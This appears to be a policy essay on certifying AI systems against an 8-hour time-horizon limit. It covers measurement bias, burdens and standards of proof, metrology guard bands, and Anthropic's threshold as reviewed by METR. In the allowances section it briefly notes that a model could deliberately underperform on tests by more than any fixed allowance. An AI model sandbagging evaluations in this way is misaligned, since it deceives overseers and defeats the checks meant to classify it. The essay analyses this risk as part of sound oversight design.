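The same concern applies to other indices of AI ability. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index behind this estimate covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

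The human times also overstate the horizon, because METR's testers lack an insider's context. If an insider works four times as fast as they do, a 6-hour horizon corresponds to 90 minutes of the insider's time. Random error in the human times can also inflate the horizon. On some kinds of work, the horizon may not be a valid measure at all. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and METR's researcher does not know why the two did not correlate.

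### Evidence from inside the companies

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data from AI companies to estimate how much the measured horizon is overstated. It estimates an adjusted 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, and from that an overstatement by a factor of 33. For Google, the estimates are about 9 minutes and a factor of 41. Dividing these factors by ten to allow for expert speed still leaves about three and four.

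Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation. Naam reads a measured 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart, which is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Dividing by ten for expert speed leaves a factor of 1.5, much less than 33. This comparison understates the gap, since Mythos Preview dates from early 2026 and OpenAI's agents in October were presumably stronger.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who cited rapid exponential growth in METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench. The critic's argument is stronger on how fast AI is improving than on how capable it is. If automatic scoring inflates all three measures, their agreement does not show that a system with a 6-hour horizon can do ordinary work that takes a person 6 hours.

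Naam also argues that ability on real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks imply, but the measured growth depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in March, and 46% and 35% in October. Drawing a success curve for each month through the geometric midpoints of those ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises by less than a third, because the October curve is shallower. These curves are crude because each is drawn through only two points, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated far beyond them. Still, the calculation suggests how Naam could find slow growth at 80% success while growth at 50%, the success rate used in the invented limit, was close to METR's trend.

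Company data are also biased, because staff choose which tasks to give to the agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed how they choose tasks as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder work each month, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents handle badly. The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

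This does not mean that a tester should subtract something from the 6 hours, because whether that figure is biased depends on what the rule asks the tester to measure. METR acknowledged in January that enlarging its task set had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. If a rule sets its limit at 8 hours on a named set of clean tasks, a shorter horizon on messy work is a reason to reconsider the limit, but it does not make the measurement wrong. The elicitation gap does matter under that rule, because a system that reaches 8.5 hours on the same tasks with a better scaffold is above the limit. A certificate should not treat the two biases as cancelling out, even though incomplete elicitation makes the figure too low and clean tasks make it too high.

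### Allowances, attestations and expiry

The simplest remedy for the elicitation gap is a fixed allowance, which the tester adds to every result. Suppose that better elicitation could add half a doubling. That multiplies the horizon by the square root of 2, or about 1.41:

- the point estimate rises from 6 hours to 8.5
- the upper bound rises from 10.7 hours to about 15

The invented system now fails even if the tester uses only the point estimate. Testing it on more tasks would not help unless the estimate fell, because even a perfectly precise measurement of 6 hours would still become 8.5 hours with the allowance. If the rule requires the upper bound to be below 8 hours and the standard error stays at 0.51 doublings, a system's measured horizon would have to be about 3.2 hours or less to pass, compared with 4.5 hours without the allowance.

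A fixed allowance is predictable and avoids case-by-case argument, but no experiment has established the right size. METR's scaffold comparison would support an allowance close to zero for two older models, while a METR researcher's highest guess for GPT-5-Codex was a full doubling. A uniform allowance is also the same for careful and careless tests, so it gives developers no reason to elicit well, and they already have reasons to test weakly. It also can't reliably cover deliberate underperformance, because a model could hold back much more than half a doubling.

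A rule could instead require a minimum elicitation effort. The tester might have to try at least two scaffolds, including the best one the developer uses, show that scores level off within the token budget, and read a sample of failed runs. But if the tester runs the whole test with several scaffolds and reports the highest horizon, random error alone will tend to push the result up. METR avoids much of this problem by choosing and adjusting the scaffold on a small development set, then measuring the horizon on a separate, larger set of tasks.

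The developer would also sign an attestation that it knows of no configuration with a materially longer horizon, though this would cover only what it knows on the day it signs. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex and updated answers to a questionnaire on key claims, so a developer can supply some of the necessary information. That arrangement would not be enough for a regulator, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and METR cautions against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

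If the required work justified a smaller allowance, such as 0.2 doublings, the invented system's estimate would be 6.9 hours and its upper bound 12.3 hours. It would still pass if judged by the point estimate and fail if judged by the upper bound, as it did before any allowance.

Because the remaining uncertainty is about tools that do not exist yet, a certificate that expires makes more sense than a larger allowance. The certificate would specify the model, the scaffold and the token budget, and would end on a set date, or earlier if better tools raised the system's score by a stated amount. A 33% gain would bring a system cleared at 6 hours to the limit, so the trigger for that system would have to be well below 33%. METR reasoned in a related way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks,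 and it treated the new model as incremental because it found no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives. A regulator could make a certificate end if any such change occurred.

If the developer serves the model from its own computers, a required effort, a small allowance and an expiry date would work reasonably well together, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access when the certificate expires. Expiry protects much less once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because people can keep using their copies with whatever tools come later. A regulator would therefore need a larger allowance at the start.

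## Who has to prove what, and how surely

A required elicitation effort and an expiry date make a certificate fairer, but the invented result still doesn't show whether the system is above or below the 8-hour limit. Without any allowance, the limit lies between the result's lower bound of 3.4 hours and its upper bound of 10.7 hours.

Legal systems have two rules for evidence of this kind. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong that party's evidence must be. In the invented case, whichever party had the burden would lose at a standard of 95% confidence, because the regulator could not prove that the system is above the limit and the developer could not prove that it is below.

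Civil courts in England and the United States mostly use a much lower standard, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. At that standard, the developer probably wins the invented case whoever bears the burden of proof, because the best estimate of the system's time horizon is below the limit. The burden then matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas under a strict standard it can change the outcome in many cases.

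A rule has to specify both who must prove what and with how much confidence. If it only required the developer to "demonstrate" that its system is below 8 hours, the developer could think any measured horizon under 8 hours was enough, while the regulator could think it had to be under about 4.5 hours.

### Deriving the standard from the costs

Decision theory offers a way to choose the standard. Let q be the probability that the system is above the limit, and let R be the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of a false classification. If a false classification costs 1 unit, a false clearance costs R units. Clearing the system then has an expected cost of qR, and refusing to clear it has an expected cost of 1 − q. Clearing is cheaper when qR < 1 − q, which rearranges to

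q < 1 / (1 + R)

To find q, the tester has to assume how plausible each horizon was before the test. The simplest assumption is a flat prior, which treats every horizon on the doubling scale as equally plausible. The 8-hour limit is 0.42 doublings, or 0.81 standard errors, above the estimate. About 21% of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point, so q is 21%.

| R | Clear if q is under | Invented system (q = 21%) |
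|---|---|---|
| 1/19 | 95% | Cleared |
| 1 | 50% | Cleared |
| 3 | 25% | Cleared |
| 9 | 10% | Refused |
| 19 | 5% | Refused |

The verdict changes when R is about 3.8. With a flat prior, each of the other rules discussed so far corresponds to a particular value of R. Going by the point estimate treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Requiring the upper bound to be below the limit treats a false clearance as 19 times as bad as a false classification. Requiring the regulator to show that the lower bound is above the limit treats a false classification as 19 times as bad as a false clearance.

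Nobody can measure R, and people who disagree about the danger of advanced AI will give estimates of R that differ by large factors. The formula is still useful because it shows what value of R a legislature's choice of standard implies, and others can then dispute that value.

It also treats every false clearance as equally bad. On a flat prior, the invented system has an 18% chance of having a horizon between 8 and 12 hours and only a 0.3% chance of having one above 16. If danger grows gradually with the horizon, a modest R is reasonable, because a wrongly cleared system would probably not be far above the limit. A large R makes more sense if some dangerous ability appears abruptly near 8 hours, or if the developer plans to publish the weights, which it could never recall.

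### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of being right

A rule that requires the upper bound to be below 8 hours gives a system exactly at the limit a 5% chance of being cleared. This is not the chance that a cleared system is above the limit.

Suppose that developers submit 200 systems, of which 180 are barely above the limit and 20 have a true horizon of 4 hours. With the standard error of the invented test, the tester clears about 5% of the first group, or 9 systems, and 62% of the second, or about 12. Of the 21 cleared systems, 9 are above the limit, so more than 40% of the certificates are wrong even though the method worked as designed.

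If the numbers were reversed, with 20 systems barely above the limit and 180 at 4 hours, the tester would wrongly clear about 1 system and correctly clear about 112. Under 1% of the certificates would be wrong. The two cases use the same test at the same confidence level and differ only in the mix of systems.

With a flat prior, the two kinds of percentage coincide, which is why the 95% upper bound corresponds to a q of 5% in the table. But a flat prior is doubtful for a frontier system. If the developer's previous model had a well-measured horizon of 7 hours and the new model does better on every other benchmark, a measured horizon of 6 hours is probably too low, and the chance that the new model is above the limit is more than 21%.

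A regulator can avoid choosing a prior by writing the rule in terms of confidence bounds. This lets it control how often a system at the limit passes, but it can't tell the public what share of its certificates are right.

### If the regulator must prove that the system is above

The case for putting the burden of proof on the regulator starts from liberty. On this view, a developer that has harmed nobody should not have to buy security, undergo audits and delay its product because a test was imprecise. Governments ordinarily have to justify a restriction before they impose it, and a time-horizon limit would restrict firms because of what their systems might do.

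If the developer had to show at 95% confidence that its system was below the 8-hour limit, and the test were as noisy as the invented one, a system with a true horizon of exactly 6 hours would fail about four times in five. The legislature would have voted for 8 hours, but the burden of proof would make the effective limit much lower. Large companies could pay for bigger tests to recover some of the difference, but smaller ones might not be able to afford them.

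Proving an inability may also never end. However often a system fails a task, someone can suggest that it would have succeeded with a better scaffold, a larger budget or more effort. The developer can run another experiment each time, but it can't run every possible one. Unless the rule defines how much testing is enough, suspicion alone could keep any system in the regulated class.

These arguments are persuasive for systems well below the limit. But when a system is near or above the limit, requiring the regulator to prove that it is above makes the rule weaker as the test gets noisier. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models of early 2026, had a best estimate of about 12 hours, but its confidence interval started at 5. A regulator who needed 95% confidence could not have shown that the model was above 8 hours, and so could not have enforced an 8-hour limit against it.

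A partial remedy is to separate the duty to produce evidence from the risk of losing, as courts often do. The regulator could bear the risk of losing but have the power to demand test records, run its own tests and treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence against the developer.

### If the developer must prove that the system is below

The first argument for the opposite allocation of the burden of proof is that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can undo a serious attack or retrieve stolen weights, whereas a wrongly classified developer can appeal or release the system later and recover some of the money it lost.

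The developer also controls most of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its internal data, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. An outsider with less cooperation would have had less evidence to support its case. If the developer bears the burden of proof, withholding evidence weakens its own case.

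An earlier review by METR shows what a developer's burden of proof would mean in practice. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but judged that the report's evidence was not enough to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

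Evidence from outside the report persuaded METR. Its own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those domains. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. A regulator that considered only the developer's evidence would therefore have rejected a claim that was probably true.

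That is a reason to count evidence from either party, whoever bears the burden of proof. It also suggests that a strict burden on the developer partly tests how well the developer argues. This may be acceptable if the developer can correct its file and try again, and METR did update its review to reflect changes that Anthropic planned to make.

### Presumptions and the EU's compute threshold

A presumption avoids much of the work of proving each case. The law attaches a conclusion to a fact that is easy to establish, and the conclusion stands unless someone produces enough evidence to rebut it. Most developers accept the conclusion, so the regulator can spend its time on the few that dispute it, which is the main attraction for an agency with a small technical staff.

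Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it.

Article 52 sets out what happens next:

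1. The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will cross it.
2. It may submit arguments with the notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

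The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. The developer must therefore explain why a model above 10²⁵ operations is an exception, while the Commission must find reasons to include a model below that number. A developer that wants the Commission to reconsider such a designation must wait at least six months and give new, detailed and objective reasons.

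The Act is much clearer about the burden of proof than about the standard of proof. It attaches no number to "sufficiently substantiated", so a developer can't calculate in advance how convincing its evidence must be.

Training compute at least has a stated tolerance for error. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission accepts any method of estimating it if the developer judges its estimate accurate to within 30%. An error of that size can still matter, because a developer that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations may have used as many as 1.17 × 10²⁵. But 30% upwards is only 0.38 doublings, while the invented interval extends a full doubling in each direction. However, training compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do.

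A time-horizon rule could use a presumption and still be based on capability. The regulator might presume that any system scoring over 4 hours on a short screening test is above the limit, and let the developer rebut this with a full evaluation. Who pays for the full evaluation would depend on the screening result. If the full evaluation gave an estimate of 6 hours with an interval from 3 to 12, the rule would still need a standard of proof to determine whether the developer had rebutted the presumption.

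### The case for letting the point estimate decide

The regulator could instead ignore the interval and classify every system by its point estimate. There are good arguments for this even when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

The legislature may already have included a safety margin in the limit. For example, if experts think serious danger begins at 16 hours, the legislature might choose 8 to be safe. Requiring the upper bound to be below 8 hours would then add a second margin for the same risk. It would also make the effective limit depend on the quality of each test, so two systems with the same measured horizon could get different verdicts because one was tested on more tasks.

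Under the point-estimate rule, poor data do not automatically favor either party. Developers and courts can understand the rule, and courts have already had to decide similar questions about breath tests and speed cameras. A system exactly at the limit passes about half the time, which is a reasonable compromise when R is close to 1.

The rule is weak because R may be far from 1, and because a legislature that builds unstated caution into the limit can't adjust it for the noise in a particular test. If the standard error doubled, a system with a true horizon of 16 hours would get a point estimate under 8 hours about 16% of the time, compared with 2.5% in the invented test. The rule therefore needs a minimum standard of test quality. With that condition, it is a strong candidate for duties that cost little and can be reversed, such as reporting, but a poor one for a decision to publish weights.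 A guard band, a margin between the limit and the highest passing measurement, can make the rule more cautious.

### Safeguards adopted because a company could not rule out a threshold

AI companies have already made decisions of this kind under their own policies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which were meant to make the weights harder to steal and to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did this because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had ruled this out for earlier models. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It did rule out the need for the next level of protections.

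OpenAI took a similar approach that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

Both companies in effect took on the burden of showing that a model was below the threshold. A company can accept this burden more easily when it also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and designs the safeguards, because it can stop looking for evidence whenever the search costs more than the safeguards would.

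"Cannot rule out" also does not specify how much certainty is required, since no finite test rules anything out completely. On a flat prior, the invented system has a 21% chance of being above 8 hours, a 2.5% chance of being above 12 and a 0.3% chance of being above 16. Most people would say the test rules out 16 hours but not 8, but they might disagree about 12. A regulator using the phrase would have to state the probability it meant.

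### Anthropic's factor of two

In 2026, the best estimate put Anthropic almost exactly at a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the test in the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

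Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to the company's policy. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of the finding. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

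METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

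The two organisations nearly agreed on the number but drew different conclusions from it, because the policy didn't state how sure Anthropic had to be that progress had doubled. In August, Anthropic in effect relied on its central estimate. For Claude Opus 4, it treated a failure to rule out the threshold as enough. Under that standard, its own private wording in August would have triggered the safeguards.

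METR's wider assessment, published the same day as its review, used newer data. It concluded that in October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the speedup could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the benchmark result behind this estimate, an acceleration of 1.9 times with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

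The rules in this section lead to different verdicts for that interval. The one-sided bounds are roughly 1.6 and 2.6, so nobody could prove at 95% confidence that the acceleration was either above or below 2. A tester who went by the point estimate would put it just below 2. With a flat prior, there is about a 40% probability that the true value is above 2, so Anthropic should act as if the acceleration had crossed the threshold whenever R is more than 1.5.

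The interval does not cover every source of doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez reports, points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. If someone gave Ord's reading the same weight as METR's, and assumed that Ord's left no chance of a true doubling, the probability of a doubling would fall to about 20%, and Anthropic should still act if R were above 4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact.

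The baseline is uncertain too. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may differ from the average rate in METR's comparison period.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable objection to publication, but it would not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy.

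Within days of METR's report, Anthropic changed its position. An earlier version of the prospectus for its planned public share sale had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that an amendment filed on 10 November stated that Anthropic had now met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

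Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because the filing looks ahead to the company's future research, while the documentation covers only Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could declare the threshold met because its policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. A time-horizon rule also needs to settle whether expected progress counts before it assigns the burden of proof. The developer's expectations for its next version are irrelevant if it only has to show that the tested system is below 8 hours, but they are part of the evidence if it has to show that it will stay below the limit until the certificate expires. In that case, the developer holds the evidence about its own expectations.

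## Choosing the line at which a measurement passes or fails

Before a laboratory can apply a burden and a standard of proof, someone has to turn them into a number. Metrologists, who study measurement, have written general rules for this, because inspectors of ball bearings, voltmeters and waste water face the same problem. The main guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a document known as JCGM 106 and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML).

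The guide distinguishes the limit on the true value, which is 8 hours in the invented case, from the highest measured value that passes. A decision rule can set this passing line at, below or above the limit, and the distance between the two is the guard band.

### At the limit, below it or above it

Simple acceptance puts the passing line at the limit, so it is the same as the point-estimate rule. It passes the invented system, measured at 6 hours. It would also pass a system measured at 7.9 hours, even though that system is almost as likely to be above the limit as below it.

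Inspectors who use simple acceptance therefore usually require a minimum quality of measurement, often stated as a limit on the expanded uncertainty U, which is twice the standard error. In OIML's example of checking measuring instruments, U may be at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed. A regulator who borrowed that fraction might cap U at a third of the 8-hour limit, or 2 hours 40 minutes. The invented test would exceed that cap, because its U is 1.02 doublings, enough to turn 8 hours into 16.

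Guarded acceptance puts the line below the limit, so that a system passes only if it is clearly below. For 95% confidence, the guard band is 1.645 standard errors, or 0.84 doublings, and the line is

8 / 2^0.84 = 4.5 hours

This is equivalent to requiring the upper bound to be below 8 hours. The invented system does not pass.

Guarded rejection puts the line above the limit, so that a system fails only if it is clearly above the limit. With the same guard band, the line is 8 × 2^0.84, or 14.3 hours. OIML gives the example of speeding tickets. If a radar has a standard error of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only from 107 km/h. For the same certainty that a system is above an 8-hour limit, the invented test would need a reading of about 24 hours, which is three times the limit and too long for METR's earlier task set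 to measure reliably.

The width of the guard band is a choice. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, lists several conventions, which would put the line in very different places:

| Rule | Guard band | Highest chance of a wrong verdict | Line in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sigma | 3U | Under 1 in a million, for a pass | Passes up to just under 1 hour |
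| Three sigma | 1.5U | 0.16%, for a pass | Passes up to 2.8 hours |
| ILAC's 2009 rule | U | 2.5%, for a pass | Passes up to 3.9 hours |
| ISO 14253-1, 2017 edition | 0.83U | 5%, for a pass | Passes up to about 4.5 hours |
| Simple acceptance | None | 50%, for a pass | Passes up to 8 hours |
| "Uncritical" | U, above the limit | 2.5%, for a fail | Fails above 16.2 hours |

ISO 14253-1 is an international standard for checking the dimensions of manufactured parts. Its default guard band is U in the older edition that OIML describes and 0.83U in the 2017 edition. A system measured at 4.2 hours would fail under the older edition and pass under the newer one, so a law that cites the standard should name the edition.

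### The risk in one verdict and the average risk

To calculate the chance that a particular verdict is wrong, let m be the measured horizon, L the limit and u the standard error, all in doublings. Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations. The chance that the system is below the limit is then

P = Φ((L − m) / u)

The risk of wrongly clearing a system is the chance that its true time horizon is above the limit, and the risk of wrongly classifying it as above the limit is the remaining probability. With an 8-hour limit and a standard error of 0.51 doublings, the chance that the system is above the limit is 5% if its measured time horizon is 4.5 hours, 21% at 6 hours, 50% at 8, 87% at 12 and 95% at 14.3.

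OIML uses this formula when the tester knows so little beforehand that nearly all the information comes from the measurement, which amounts to assuming a flat prior.

A regulator may also want to know how many mistakes a rule will produce over many systems. That depends on how many systems are close to the limit, because a test rarely misjudges a system that is far from it. Let g(x) describe how common each true horizon x is, and let a be the passing line. The average risks are

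False clearance = ∫ g(x) Φ((a − x) / u) dx, over all x above L

False classification = ∫ g(x) [1 − Φ((a − x) / u)] dx, over all x below L

Each integral multiplies the share of systems at each true horizon by the chance that the test misclassifies them, then adds up the results.

Suppose that 1,000 systems have a typical true horizon of 4 hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling. About 159 of them are above 8 hours. If the tester gives every system one of two verdicts, the rules produce these mistakes:

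| Rule | Line | False clearances | False classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 4.5 hours | 2 | 286 |
| Simple acceptance | 8 hours | 35 | 63 |
| Guarded rejection | 14.3 hours | 111 | 3 |

Guarded acceptance nearly eliminates false clearances, but almost two-thirds of the systems it rejects are below the limit. If a false clearance is less than about seven times as bad as a false classification, simple acceptance is better overall for this group.

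In one of OIML's examples, a factory makes resistors of which 10% are out of tolerance. Its meter's standard error is a third of the spread among the resistors. A guard band of a quarter of U cuts the share of bad resistors among those shipped to about 1%, and the factory scraps 7 of every 90 good ones. In the invented group of AI systems, the standard error is half of the spread, so the same protection would fail a larger share of the systems that are within the limit.

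The factory can also expect next month's resistors to resemble this month's, but at the recent pace of progress among leading AI systems, the typical horizon among the 1,000 systems could double from 4 to 8 hours in four months. False clearances under simple acceptance would then rise from 35 to 75, even with the same test and limit.

The risk of error in a single verdict can also be high even when the average risk is low. ILAC notes that an instrument can pass under a rule whose average false-acceptance risk is 2%, even though the risk for that particular instrument is close to 50%. That may be acceptable for a company with thousands of voltmeters, but a regulator that certifies a few powerful AI systems each year should pay more attention to the risk in each verdict.

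### What the laboratory must settle before it measures

ISO/IEC 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories, does not prescribe a guard band. Its 2017 edition defines a decision rule as one that describes how a laboratory will account for measurement uncertainty when it states whether something meets a requirement. ILAC quotes the clauses that apply:

- When a customer asks for a pass or fail, the laboratory must clearly define the requirement and the decision rule. It must agree the rule with the customer unless the requirement already contains one.
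- The laboratory must document the rule, taking into account the risks of false acceptance and false rejection and the statistical assumptions behind it.
- The report must state which results the verdict covers, which requirements the item meets or fails, and which rule the laboratory applied.

ILAC expects the agreement to come before the measurements, since the same reading can pass with one guard band and fail with another.

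ILAC reasons that whoever receives the verdict chooses the decision rule and bears the risk of a mistake. That reasoning fits horizon tests poorly, because a developer that pays for a test would be the laboratory's customer, but other people would bear much of the harm from a false clearance. The regulator should therefore write the rule into the requirement, which laboratories would then have to follow.

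### Between 4.5 and 14.3 hours

If a tester must have 95% confidence to declare a system either below or above the limit, every reading between 4.5 and 14.3 hours is undetermined. This range spans 1.7 doublings. If the horizon of the best available system doubles every four months, it takes about seven months to pass through the range, and the newest and most capable systems released in that time would get no verdict. At METR's long-run rate of six to seven months per doubling, it takes 10 to 12 months.

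Metrology offers little help with what to do after an inconclusive result. ISO 10576, a standard for judging conformity from uncertain measurements, gives no rules for this, according to BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*. To get fewer inconclusive results, the tester can use the standard's two-stage procedure. iTeh's *Statistical methods* describes the second stage as reducing the risk of a wrong decision.

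If the second stage uses as many new, independent tasks as the first, combining the results cuts the standard error from 0.51 doublings to 0.36 and narrows the undetermined zone to between 5.3 and 12 hours. A combined estimate of 6 hours would still be undetermined. More testing works well for systems far from the limit, but a system with a true horizon of 7.5 hours could remain undetermined on almost any testing budget. The tester must also specify the second stage in advance, because someone who can keep testing until a system passes will clear too many systems that should fail.

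Provisional duties avoid the wait, and a four-way verdict that ILAC describes could support them. It gives a "conditional pass" to readings inside the guard band but below the limit, and a "conditional fail" to readings just above the limit. The invented system would get a conditional pass. Its developer might have to report incidents, secure the weights and not publish them, while the more burdensome duties waited for better evidence. But since leading systems could spend seven months or more in the zone, these provisional duties might in practice become the main form of regulation.

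The legislature can also choose a default verdict for every undetermined system. Presuming that these systems are above the limit makes the rule guarded acceptance and puts the burden of proof on the developer, while presuming that they are below it makes the rule guarded rejection and puts the burden on the regulator. Applying a default takes little time or money, but it gives an undetermined system measured at 5 hours the same verdict as one measured at 14 hours.

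A combination seems best. Provisional duties could apply from the first reading, and the developer could have a few months to pay for a second stage of testing. If the result was still undetermined after that, the default verdict could take effect. Without a deadline, a developer that found the provisional duties cheaper than full regulation would have little reason to finish testing.

### Anti-doping limits

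Anti-doping authorities use guarded rejection, because a positive result can end an athlete's career. The World Anti-Doping Agency sets out the method in its technical document on decision limits, published in Latvian as WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai* (2019). For some substances, an athlete breaks the rules only above a threshold concentration. The laboratory reports a violation only if the reading exceeds a higher decision limit:

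decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × maximum permitted standard error

For salbutamol, an asthma drug, the threshold is 1.0 microgram per millilitre of urine and the maximum standard error is 0.10. The formula gives 1.16, which WADA rounds to 1.2. The laboratory reports a reading between 1.0 and 1.2 as negative, but advises the authorities to consider it when they plan targeted tests. A horizon rule could similarly clear undetermined systems and schedule their successors for early testing.

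The guard band is the same for every laboratory. A laboratory must show that its own standard error is no larger than the maximum, but it can't move the decision limit by claiming a smaller error. WADA derives the maximum mostly from the spread of results across laboratories in the same quality-assessment rounds. For certain substances that the body produces naturally, WADA adds no guard band because the threshold already includes measurement uncertainty, as a horizon limit might.

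A guard band allows for errors in a reading, but not for doubts about what the reading means. The cyclist Chris Froome had an adjusted salbutamol reading of 1,428 nanograms per millilitre, above the decision limit of 1,200. According to Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*, he was able to show how a permitted dose could have produced it. A more precise measurement would not have settled the case, because the dispute was about how much he had inhaled. Similarly, a system could have a correctly measured horizon of 15 hours on METR's tasks and still lack the abilities that a rule was meant to address. Its developer would need a way to argue this that is separate from any guard band.

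### Diesel emissions and the size of the margin

The European Union also set the failing line for diesel cars above the legal limit, but its margin protected manufacturers. The Euro 6 standard limited a diesel car's nitrogen oxides to 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the EU introduced emissions tests on real roads, the European Commission multiplied that limit by a "conformity factor". The factor was 2.1 for new models from September 2017 and was to fall to 1.5 from January 2020. A car could therefore emit 168 milligrams per kilometre at first, and later 120, without failing the road test.

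The Commission justified the final margin of 0.5 by citing the uncertainty of portable measuring equipment. The other 0.6 gave manufacturers time to adapt their cars and was unrelated to measurement uncertainty.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors. In December 2018, the EU's General Court ruled for the cities, holding that the Commission had in effect changed the Euro 6 limit and had no power to do so. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in January 2022 because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they could not bring the case. It did not decide whether the factors were lawful. The Commission reduced the margin for measurement uncertainty to 0.43 in 2018 and to 0.10 in 2023.

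Guarded rejection in the invented case amounts to a conformity factor of 1.8, between the two that the cities challenged. Anyone can check this factor because it follows from a stated standard error and confidence level, and it would shrink if the test improved. If a legislature wants to give developers time to adapt, it should write a separate transition period into the law, because an agency that adds such leeway to the guard band raises the limit without saying so.

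### What a time horizon lacks

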